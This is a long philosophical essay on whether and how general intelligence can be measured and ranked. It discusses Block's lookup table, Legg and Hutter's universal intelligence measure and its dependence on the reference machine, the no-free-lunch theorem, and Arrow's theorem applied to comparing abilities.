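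Both arguments proceed by small steps, like the puzzle of the heap. Each round of unrolling leaves the behaviour unchanged but replaces a little working-out with retrieval, and Block would say that this is how the intelligence is gradually lost. McDermott has shown that we can't dismiss the table just by describing how it finds its entries, but he hasn't shown that it thinks. We may not need to settle this to judge added abilities, because carrying the table doesn't seem to make a person more intelligent in either case. If Block is right, the person has a store of other people's answers. If McDermott is right, the person may be carrying a second mind, rather like someone with an expert on the phone.

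*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to Block differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Anyone who argues this has to say which of the machine's replies would show that.

### The alien on the radio

Chen and colleagues argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and would say the same of a brain that survived in a vat. They also mention Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence" and that people who insist on a body are biased towards humans. If they are right, giving the alien arms would let it do more without making it more intelligent, as with sensors.

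Daniel Story pointed out in the Daily Nous comments that the alien lacks some core human cognitive abilities, such as motor control. It might be intelligent, but it would not have general intelligence under Chen and colleagues' initial definition. Story also found it puzzling that they accused others of human-centredness when their own definition uses humans as the standard.

Chen and colleagues could reply that they said "almost all" cognitive tasks, but the strength of that reply depends on how finely we divide up the tasks that involve movement. They could also deny that movement is a cognitive task. That is true of what the muscles do, but controlling them is cognitive. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list grasping with five fingers among the things that require intelligence, and catching a ball requires predicting where it will go while the arm is already moving, so an alien that learned to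 catch would gain a cognitive ability as well as a physical one.

Another commenter, Will Conner, suspected that Chen and colleagues had shifted from "intelligence" to "general intelligence". The alien example may show that something without a body can be intelligent, but they needed to show that it can be generally intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a related shift, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Conner thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals when the situation changes, and pursue them adaptively. On this view, a body matters because it gives an agent feedback to adapt to.

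This adds the criterion that an ability should *cope with changed conditions*. A listener can't easily tell whether the alien meets it, because the voice on the radio might be coming from Block's table. Surprising questions won't help, because the table contains a sensible reply to anything anyone can type. A table from last year would lack this year's news, but Block says that a castaway would be just as ignorant and could still be intelligent. The machine also runs out of replies after an hour, but Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could converse for five hundred years.

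### The bee, the beaver and the engineer

Bees inherit the ability to build hives, and beavers inherit the ability to build dams. A human engineer inherits neither ability, but could design a concrete dam with hexagonal cells inside for strength after watching both animals. Suppose we could give an ordinary adult either the bee's instinct or a much better ability to pick up ideas from whatever they watched. The better learning ability looks like a real gain in intelligence, while the instinct would just make the adult an expert in honeycomb.

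One explanation is that the engineer *learned* what the bee was born with, which fits Wang's emphasis on learning. But it is not obvious why the history of an ability should matter. If one person studied calculus for years, another knew it from birth, and both could apply it to the same new problems, it would be strange to credit only the first. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year.

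Weakening the criterion to count any ability that its owner *could* have learned would make it too broad. A form of echolocation would qualify, since some blind people have learned to judge where objects are by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. The line between instinct and learning is also blurred in humans. Evolution prepared us to walk, so people learn it much more easily than calculus, although walking is the harder problem by any objective standard.

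### Where the criteria conflict

The table applies the criteria to each ability as if it were added to an otherwise ordinary adult. The entries are rough judgements, and some depend on what else we assume about the case.

| Added ability | Processes information? | Carries over? | Learned or learnable? | Copes with change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric sense | Only the interpreting part | Little | Doubtful | Somewhat |
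| Faculty for reading code | Yes | Depends on the owner | Built in | Yes, with new programs |
| One secret string | No | No | Yes, by being told | No |
| Block's table | Only retrieves | No | Only in principle | For an hour |
| Control of a body | Yes, but not the muscles | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Hive-building instinct | Yes | No | No | Within limits |
| Learning from bee and beaver | Yes | Yes | Largely inborn | Yes |

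Whether an ability was learned is the worst criterion. Knowing the secret string meets it, because anyone can learn the string by being told. The ability to learn from bees and beavers, which most deserves to count as intelligence, largely fails it, because people are born with most of that ability. A mind can't acquire all its ability to learn by learning. Still, a learned skill is useful evidence, because an agent that has learned to do something nobody designed it to do probably has a more general ability behind that skill.

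Judging an added ability by how much information it processes can give a different answer from judging it by how many tasks it helps with. The hive-building instinct requires plenty of processing but helps only with building hives. Extra memory stores information without working anything out, yet it helps with many tasks. The forgetful System B would do better on almost any long project if its memory improved. Most people would probably call the improved B more intelligent, so an ability that does no processing of its own can still make a mind more intelligent if it makes the rest of the mind's processing more effective.

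The criteria of coping with change and processing conflict in the case of Block's table, which handles every surprise for an hour but works nothing out. Block describes a harder case, a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would respond to new situations exactly as you would, and could do so for years without a bigger memory. Block thinks it is not intelligent, because it is calculating particle paths and not thinking about philosophy or anything else, though he admits that this would take some discussion. Unlike the table, which retrieves recorded sentences, the particle computer works everything out. It also copes with change as well as the person it simulates, so if it lacks intelligence, none of these criteria explains why.

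An ability that carries over to other tasks seems closest to what people mean when they say a mind has become more intelligent. This criterion separates the engineer from the bee, explains why a gift for code matters more in some minds than in others, and counts memory but not the secret string. Abilities carry over to different degrees, and the tasks have to be reasonably different. Someone who can tie both shoelaces and a ribbon hasn't shown much generality, because the two tasks are so similar.

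### How far to trust these judgements

All the judges of these cases are human, and we may be too impressed by minds like our own. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who argue against any single scale of intelligence, point out that humans succeed in only a tiny range of environments. In the deep sea or the middle of the sky, almost all our plans would fail. Calling a language model unintelligent after leaving it on a server in the desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for performing poorly in the sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why apes shouldn't be the standard for general intelligence, since apes presumably have it despite being bad at spelling.

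Maudlin answers the charge of bias by arguing that our concept of intelligence starts from what we do. We attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to think they are doing something appropriately similar. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. In a grocery store a glance is usually enough, but not if we know people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a good answer from an unassisted human is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine that engineers built.

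This is a good account of evidence, but it leaves open which similarities are the appropriate ones, and Maudlin concedes that we don't understand how humans do what they do. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and that psychologists then find their minds work differently. For example, we might reason directly with English sentences while they first translate them into a more logical language. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this difference that Martians aren't intelligent. He rules out the table because its processing lacks "richness", but he can't say much about what that richness is.

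Our imagination is also unreliable at this scale. Nobody can picture a table with more entries than the universe has room for, so we picture something smaller and more stupid. McDermott suspects that many people who think an unintelligent program could pass the test are imagining a longer version of a simple chatbot. We also overestimate simple programs. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist, mainly by looking for key words such as "father" and replying with stock phrases. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

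Language is a good test of whether we favour our own abilities. Most people would say that language makes humans much more intelligent. Yet, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, language comes easily to us because of how our minds are built, which makes it rather like Yudkowsky's faculty for reading code. The best reason for treating the two differently is that language helps with almost everything people do, including planning, teaching and keeping records. But minds that lived inside computers might find reading code just as widely useful, and think of human conversation as a specialised skill.

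How widely an ability carries over therefore depends on which tasks we count. Kenny Easwaran, another Daily Nous commenter, thinks humans are clearly more general than thermostats and calculators, and probably more general than most bacteria and plants. But he thinks corporations, governments, some AI systems and a good number of animals have ranges too different from ours for either side to be "more general". To rank them against us, we would need a list of tasks that nobody drew up with humans in mind.

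## Averaging performance over all possible environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed scoring agents on every task that a computer could set, a list that wasn't drawn up with humans in mind. Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that most of them amount to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

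### Actions, observations and rewards

In formal measures, an *environment* is anything that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent has to learn its goal from the rewards because some agents, such as dogs, can't understand a goal explained in words. Formally the goal is always to collect reward, but that could mean winning at chess in one environment and escaping from a maze in another.

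In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses each round whether 0, 1 or 2 of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a better player will eventually notice and change the guess. The agent is just a *policy*, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. It makes no difference whether a program or a person carries out the rule.

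An agent's score in an environment is its *expected* total reward, the average over all the ways the interaction could go. Which of two agents scores higher can depend on how long the interaction lasts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 per round after that. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would limit how far ahead it is worth planning, and looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the balance between early and late rewards is built into each environment.

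### Weighting environments by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, so these tests already reward people for using Occam's razor. With this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average.

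*Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*, measures how simple something is. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the thing on a chosen *reference machine*, which we can think of as a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short loop can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has a high *K* because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. The *K* of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of complexity 1 has a weight of 1/2 and one of complexity 2 has a weight of 1/4.

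If μ is an environment and *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in it, the agent's *universal intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments.

Legg and Hutter check the formula by considering how some agents would score. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off does better than Deep Blue, since nearly every environment has some regularity it can use. It does better still if its table covers the last two rounds, because it can then learn, for example, to alternate between two actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score by definition. It considers every computable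 environment it might be in, weights each by simplicity and by how well it fits the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Averaging over environments also separates intelligence from luck. Suppose a stranger offers you twenty ten-dollar notes, one by one. You get each note if you say yes and lose it if you say no, but if you say yes to the thirteenth, the stranger shoots you. By then, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, and will die. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. But such patterns continue in many simple environments, and the intelligent player will do better in those.

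The weights depend on how complex an environment is rather than how difficult it is. A very complex environment may still give full reward whatever the agent does. Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects to favouring simple environments because Occam's razor favours shorter answers, whereas the programs in this measure are questions. Longer questions tend to be harder, so arguably they should have more weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because this rewards agents for using Occam's razor, which is a good reason if the world we care about is mostly simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

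### What an extra ability is worth

Under this measure, an extra ability is worth the additional reward it brings in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight. An ability that carries over to many environments therefore tends to count for more, as it did in our judgements about the bee and the engineer. Knowing the secret string of 256 random bits counts for almost nothing, because an environment that rewards an agent for producing the string has to contain its hash. The hash takes about 256 bits to describe, so the environment's weight is at most about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

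The measure gives simpler environments more weight, so one environment of complexity 5 counts as much as about 33 million environments of complexity 30. An ability that helps in a single five-bit game could therefore raise the score more than one that helps with a vast range of complicated work.

The formula has no obvious place for an electric sense, because every agent receives the same symbols from a given environment. It also doesn't matter how the agent processes them. Legg and Hutter say they would not care if an agent with a very high score turned out to be a gigantic lookup table like Block's, since it would still solve a huge range of problems.

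They are unsure how well humans would score. People should cope with extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for information from the senses, and that specialization might not help much with abstract symbols. They suggest that humans may not score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

### Changing the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, because a pattern that takes one line to describe in one programming language may take a page in another. To see how this affects rankings, suppose the only environments are a coin game, a maze and a card game, with complexities 1, 2 and 3. System D is excellent at the coin game and poor at the others. System E is mediocre at the coin game and good at the others.

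| | Coin game | Maze | Card game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System D's reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| System E's reward | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Weights on the original machine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | D 0.525, E 0.5 |
| Weights on another machine | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | D 0.2625, E 0.65 |

On the original machine, D's total is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and E's is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so D is slightly ahead. Another machine might have a short program for the card game and a longer one for the coin game, swapping their complexities. E would then be far ahead, although both agents behave as before.

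Any universal machine can simulate any other if we give it an interpreter, a program that translates between them. By a well-known theorem, changing machines therefore changes *K* by at most the length of the interpreter. An extra hundred bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is a million bits, but each bit added to *K* halves the weight. In the table, changes of at most two bits were enough to change some weights by a factor of four and reverse the ranking. A hundred-bit interpreter allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

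Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hibbard showed that it can be large. For any environment, such as chess, we can build a machine on which the one-symbol program "1" produces that environment and every other program has to begin with a long row of zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and lengthening the row makes the combined weight of all the other environments as small as we like. On this machine, Deep Blue would rank above any generalist that was noticeably worse at chess.

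Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI can score near zero under a different reference machine. They let the machine determine the weights, as before, but discount later rewards and use a slightly larger class of environments. Given an AIXI built for one machine, they construct an environment in which its first action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. Some other reference machine gives this environment all but a tiny fraction ε of the total weight. Under that machine's weights, the original AIXI scores at most ε, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

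They also proved that any computable policy, even "do nothing", comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. The proof uses what they call a *dogmatic prior*:

1. Pick the policy, and construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is 0 forever.
2. Choose a machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of only ε/2.
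3. An agent that obeys the policy sees exactly what it would see in the ordinary mixture, so it never gets any evidence against the threat.
4. Departing from the policy therefore has an expected reward below ε. Obeying is better as long as it offers more than ε.

The best agent on this machine follows the policy as long as its expected future reward from doing so stays above ε. With a small enough ε, this lasts until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible, so the policy scores almost as high as the best agent. If we instead pick a policy that is nearly the worst on an ordinary machine, the AIXI built for the dogmatic machine follows it and scores close to the minimum on the ordinary one.

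Ruling out such perverse machines requires a definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but they can't find a definition that excludes them. We could require the new machine and some trusted machine to have short interpreters for each other, but we would still have to choose the trusted machine. The requirement also may not exclude much, since a dogmatic machine for a simple policy doesn't need a long interpreter. When ε is 0.001, the dogmatic machine can simulate the ordinary one with about ten extra bits. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily other machines simulate them, and found that the calculation has no solution.

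Exploration can help an agent that starts with bad assumptions. Tor Lattimore designed a version of AIXI that explores more and eventually does well on average whatever machine it starts from, although it sometimes takes actions that it predicts will probably turn out very badly. Exploration doesn't fix the measure, though, because someone still has to choose the machine that sets the weights.

### Why no agent dominates another

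Comparing agents by dominance requires no weights on environments. But Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it, so dominance can't rank any agent above another.

To prove this, suppose that agent Y dominates agent X. The two must behave differently somewhere, so take a sequence of events after which they first choose different actions. Consider an environment that replays those events, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one X chooses, and 0 forever otherwise. X beats Y in this environment, so Y does not dominate X. A computer can simulate the environment even if X's policy is not computable, because the program only has to store one finite sequence of events and one action.

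Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Even an agent that presses the same button forever has buddy environments, so not even AIXI dominates it. System C dominated System A only because we had scored them on just four tasks. If we add every computable environment to the list, A will score higher than C in some of them, unless the two always behave identically.

We could apply Sen's intersection approach to reference machines, ranking X above Y only when X scores higher on all of them. But by the same construction, one machine can put nearly all its weight on an environment that favours X, and another on an environment that favours Y. So if we admit every machine, we can't rank any two agents that behave differently.

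### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about search problems, such as finding the mixture of chemicals that makes the best drug. It shows that all search methods that never test the same point twice do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. On average, a method that moves towards higher values takes just as long to find the highest value as a method that moves towards lower ones.

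With three points that can each have a value of 0 or 1, for example, there are eight possible problems. Whatever a searcher finds at the first point, four problems remain. Two of them have a 1 at the second point and two have a 1 at the third, so the searcher has no reason to try one point before the other. When all problems count equally, the values already found give no information about the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of this result for learning from examples. If there are ten possible labels and every way of assigning them is equally likely, any learner will get 90 per cent of new cases wrong on average.

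Hibbard proves a similar result for agents in environments that have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier one. If all such environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent has the same measured intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard points out that the physical universe arguably never repeats a state either. People still learn to predict it because they notice that new situations resemble old ones.

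Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, prove this for search problems. The theorem holds exactly when rearranging a problem's values among its points never changes its probability. Weighting by simplicity breaks this condition. Suppose that one point out of a million has the value 1 and the rest have 0. A very short program can describe the problem if that point is the first, but if it is a typical point, the program also has to give its position, which takes about 20 bits. The two problems contain the same values in a different order, but the simpler one is more probable, so the first point is a better place to start looking.

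The advantage in search problems is smaller than we might hope. Finding one special point, like a needle in a haystack, is a problem that is simple to describe, but a failed attempt gives no clue about where to look next. If every position is equally likely, finding the needle among a million points takes about 500,000 attempts on average, whatever the method. Everitt and colleagues show that, because such problems keep some weight, the expected length of a search still grows in proportion to the number of points. They add that the proportion may be tiny, so some methods could still be far better than others. For predicting sequences, however, a preference for simplicity is close to optimal.

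We therefore need unequal weights if we want some agents to rank above others, but the theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. An inverted Occam's razor, with extra weight on environments where patterns tend to break as soon as they become obvious, would also rank some agents above others.

### Tests built on the idea

Nobody can compute universal intelligence exactly, because finding *K* requires knowing which programs eventually stop, and no general method can determine that. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing *K* with a measure that also counts running time, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) made a similar proposal.

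Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided computing *K* by generating environments from programs written at random, one symbol at a time. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average over the sample gives simple environments more weight. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

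They tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. Random play scored lowest, followed by the simplest agent, which only tracked the average reward for each action, then three standard learning programs, and finally a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, the approximation of AIXI no longer scored highest because it learned slowly, while the other agents stayed in the same order. The ranking therefore depends on how much experience the agents get, as it did with the quick agent and the explorer.

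Changing the number of symbols or swapping the order of observations and rewards made little difference to the results. This is some evidence that the worst cases are rare in practice. But all these versions were similar variants of one language, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. Many of the environments they examined with about 30 symbols also seemed incomprehensible.

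Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave humans a related test that used small environments with random connections between states. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the value of each action. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. They may well be right, and a test that leaves out human content to avoid favouring humans can easily favour something else.

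*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) lets the weights differ between agents. Its measure, "pragmatic general intelligence", is how well an agent achieves goals relative to a chosen distribution of goals and environments, which can reflect those the agent actually meets. This suits humans and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialized for their surroundings. However, if we weight a dolphin's score by life in the sea and a person's by life on land, both may score highly, and we can't tell from the scores which is more intelligent. To compare them, we would need to choose one distribution for both.

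Goertzel's other version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also accounts for the computing resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter don't think these belong in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure does reward learning from little data, which is central to François Chollet's rival definition. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) studies energy use and replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This is easy to compute, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights.

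The newest related test, presented in *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), uses a language model as the reference machine. It extends the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. In the C-test, test-takers predict the next letter in a series such as a, d, g, j, and difficulty is measured by the length and running time of the program that generates the series. The test excludes ambiguous series such as a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with c if each letter appears once more than the one before, or with d if every letter after a appears twice.

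In the new version, the programs are prompts in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A prompt takes few bits if the model gives it a high probability after seeing the series, and the number of steps the model needs to carry it out adds to the difficulty. The test ran on small models with about 14 billion parameters, yet its difficulty ratings correlated at −0.79 with twelve other models' performance on the questions. The models' overall results correlated at 0.76 with Epoch AI's capabilities index.

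Using a language model makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, because what counts as simple now depends on human culture. But this also makes the test favour humans, whereas Legg and Hutter hoped for a measure that favours no species. An alien might find the Mediterranean question as obscure as a random string. Like the original C-test, the test also presents finished sequences, so it can't show how well an agent explores. Legg and Hutter objected to the C-test on these grounds in 2007, arguing that success in the real world requires more than passive observation.

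### What the measure still achieves

Universal intelligence gives a precise reason to rank a crude general learner above Deep Blue without appealing to any human skill. It also puts very simple programs and the theoretical best agent on one scale, once we have chosen a reference machine. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still places definitions of this kind, based on adapting to many environments, among the closest to a consensus.

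Some of its rankings are also fairly stable. A learner that remembers two rounds can exploit almost everything that a learner with one round can, and more. Their order reverses only under a machine that gives heavy weight to environments where the extra memory is harmful. Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of machine made little difference to such comparisons. The intersection approach may therefore rank many pairs if we apply it only to machines that people would seriously propose, but nobody has tested enough machines to know how many.

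Agents with different strengths are harder to rank, and the measure mainly helps to state exactly what people disagree about. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's formula as one of a large family of measures that weight the environments differently. System D scores higher than System E whenever the coin game has more than 1.2 times the combined weight of the maze and the card game. Anyone who accepts this way of scoring and thinks D is more intelligent has to defend giving the coin game that much weight.

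## Votes, averages and the choice of weights

A weighted total requires weights and a common unit, and real capability profiles seldom have a common unit. We could try to do without either by counting each ability as one vote for the agent that scores higher on it. When we compare two agents, the one with more votes ranks higher. Ordinal scores are enough for this, because only the order of the agents on each ability matters.

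This rule puts System B first. B beats both A and C by three votes to one, losing only on memory. C beats A by one vote to none, with three ties. But the size of a lead doesn't affect the vote, so B would win by the same margin if its memory score fell from 20 to 0. The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. If we split memory into memory for faces, facts, routes and instructions, and B trails on all four, it loses to both A and C by four votes to three.

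### When the votes form a cycle

Voting can also fail to produce a ranking at all. Take three new agents with scores from 1 to 3.

| Agent | Reasoning | Language | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose agent X beats Y on reasoning and memory, Y beats Z on reasoning and language, and Z beats X on language and memory. Each agent loses to one of the others on two of the three abilities, so none of them is the most intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering this paradox, which he described for elections in 1785.

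A tester who ran a knockout contest might not notice the cycle, and whoever draws up the schedule can choose which agent is ranked most intelligent. If X meets Y first and the winner meets Z, Z wins the contest. If Y meets Z first, X wins, and if Z meets X first, Y wins.

Perhaps abilities should not all get one vote each. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) point out in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that we count people's votes equally out of fairness, but we don't owe fairness to abilities, and some may matter more than others. However, giving some abilities extra votes doesn't break this cycle unless one ability has more than half of all the votes. That ability then decides every comparison in which the two agents' scores on it differ.

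### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Arrow was studying how to combine people's preferences, but the theorem also applies to abilities. Suppose there are at least three agents and a finite number of abilities, and we know only how the agents rank on each ability. No rule for combining these rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

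1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible set of profiles.
2. *Ordering.* The result is always a total order, perhaps with ties.
3. *Weak Pareto.* An agent that scores higher than another on every ability ranks higher overall.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The ranking of two agents depends only on how those two compare on each ability, so a third agent makes no difference.
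5. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no single ability such that whoever scores higher on it always ranks higher overall.

Every familiar rule breaks at least one condition. Majority voting can produce cycles, and dominance leaves some pairs unranked, so neither always gives a total order. Ranking agents by reasoning alone breaks the non-dictatorship condition, because one capability determines the whole ranking.

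The Borda count, which awards points for each place, breaks the independence condition. Suppose that agents P, Q, R and S finish in that order on reasoning, and in the order Q, P, R, S on both language and memory. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, Q gets 11 points and P gets 10. The makers of R and S then train them until they reason better than Q, though still worse than P. Q drops to last place on reasoning and now has 9 points, while P still has 10, so P ranks above Q although neither has changed. Any score that depends on an agent's position in a pool can have this fault.

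The example of X, Y and Z also shows why the conditions lead to a dictator. A set of abilities is *winning* if an agent that leads another on exactly those abilities always ranks higher. If reasoning and memory form a winning set, and so do reasoning and language, then X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, so a consistent rule has to rank X above Z. But X leads Z only on reasoning, so reasoning, the overlap between the two winning sets, must be a winning set by itself.

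Arrow's conditions also imply that, for any set of abilities, either that set or the set of all the other abilities is winning. So either reasoning wins by itself or language and memory win together. If language and memory win together, then either language wins by itself or reasoning and memory win together. If reasoning and memory also win together, memory is the only ability in both winning pairs, so it wins by itself. One ability is therefore always a dictator, and the same argument works for any finite number of abilities.

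Dropping the first condition might avoid the impossibility result, since some profiles may never occur. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention that a person is unlikely to combine extremely high verbal intelligence with extremely poor spatial reasoning. But they add that weaker versions of the condition still lead to impossibility results. Dropping the condition is also less promising for machines, whose profiles are often unlike any human's.

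### Letting environments vote

The shrinking process requires a finite number of voters. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) avoids it by using infinitely many environments as voters. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The setting resembles Legg and Hutter's, except that it is deterministic and allows negative rewards.

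Alexander first shows why no single environment should be a dictator that decides the ranking alone. Suppose we record everything a brilliant agent does in some environment, then build a second agent that repeats those actions in order, whatever it observes. The second agent gets exactly the same reward in that environment, just as someone could beat a completely predictable chess program by copying the moves of an earlier win. If that environment decided the ranking, every agent would therefore count as exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores its surroundings.

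With infinitely many voters, a rule can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator. Alexander relies on a 1972 result by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, which links such rules to *ultrafilters*. An ultrafilter is a collection of winning sets that obeys four rules:

1. The empty set does not win.
2. A winning set still wins if we add more environments to it.
3. The overlap between any two winning sets wins.
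4. For every set, either that set or the set of all other environments wins.

An ultrafilter is *free* if no single environment forms a winning set. Given a free ultrafilter, Alexander counts X as more intelligent than Y if the environments in which X earns more form a winning set. Under this rule, any two agents are either ranked or tied. The ranking has no cycles, because if X earns more than Y in one winning set and Y earns more than Z in another, then X earns more than Z in every environment the two sets share, and those shared environments also form a winning set.

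Nobody can use the rule, because mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but also that it is impossible, in a precise sense, to exhibit one. Suppose X does better in the even-numbered environments and Y does better in the odd-numbered ones. The rule must rank one above the other, but its definition doesn't determine which.

Under every free ultrafilter, an agent that does better than another in the first trillion environments but worse in all the rest ranks lower. No single environment wins, so the set of all the others must win, and by the third rule we can remove any finite number of environments and still have a winning set. Real tests contain a finite number of tasks, so no test result could affect the ranking. As Alexander notes, Legg and Hutter's measure has the opposite bias, since simple environments carry almost all the weight.

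Alexander accepts that the rule is useless for calculation and values it for the theorems it makes possible. One theorem is about teams in which the first observation determines which of two members acts. Replacing both members with more intelligent ones always makes such a team more intelligent. This doesn't always hold if we measure intelligence by average reward, because each new member might have a higher average than the one it replaced but do slightly worse in the environments where it acts for the team.

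The theorem holds because the rule ignores the size of a win. A lead of 10,000 units of reward counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times larger. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of reward between environments, but the rule also lets a narrow win in one environment cancel out a large loss in another.

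Someone still has to choose the *electorate*, which consists of a list of environments and an ultrafilter. This choice replaces the choice of weights and is no easier to justify. A list of games against chess programs, for example, gives a ranking of chess players. Alexander suggests that different electorates may measure different kinds of intelligence, and that this explains why some agents seem hard to compare. The electorate also determines how much caution is worth. A copy of an agent that stops as soon as it has earned one unit of reward does better than the original where later punishments are heavy, and worse where large rewards are still to come.

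### Escaping through a common scale

Arrow's theorem assumes that we know only the order of the agents on each ability. Amartya Sen showed that knowing the sizes of the gaps between agents doesn't help unless we can also compare a gap on one ability with a gap on another.

Shared grades are one kind of common scale. We could grade every ability as poor, fair, good or excellent, and rank agents by their middle grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, with an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. If the scores of X, Y and Z are grades on a shared scale, each agent has a middle grade of 2, and the cycle becomes a three-way tie. However, the method requires "good" memory to be as good as "good" language. If the abilities have very different thresholds for the same grade, a result similar to Arrow's applies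 again.

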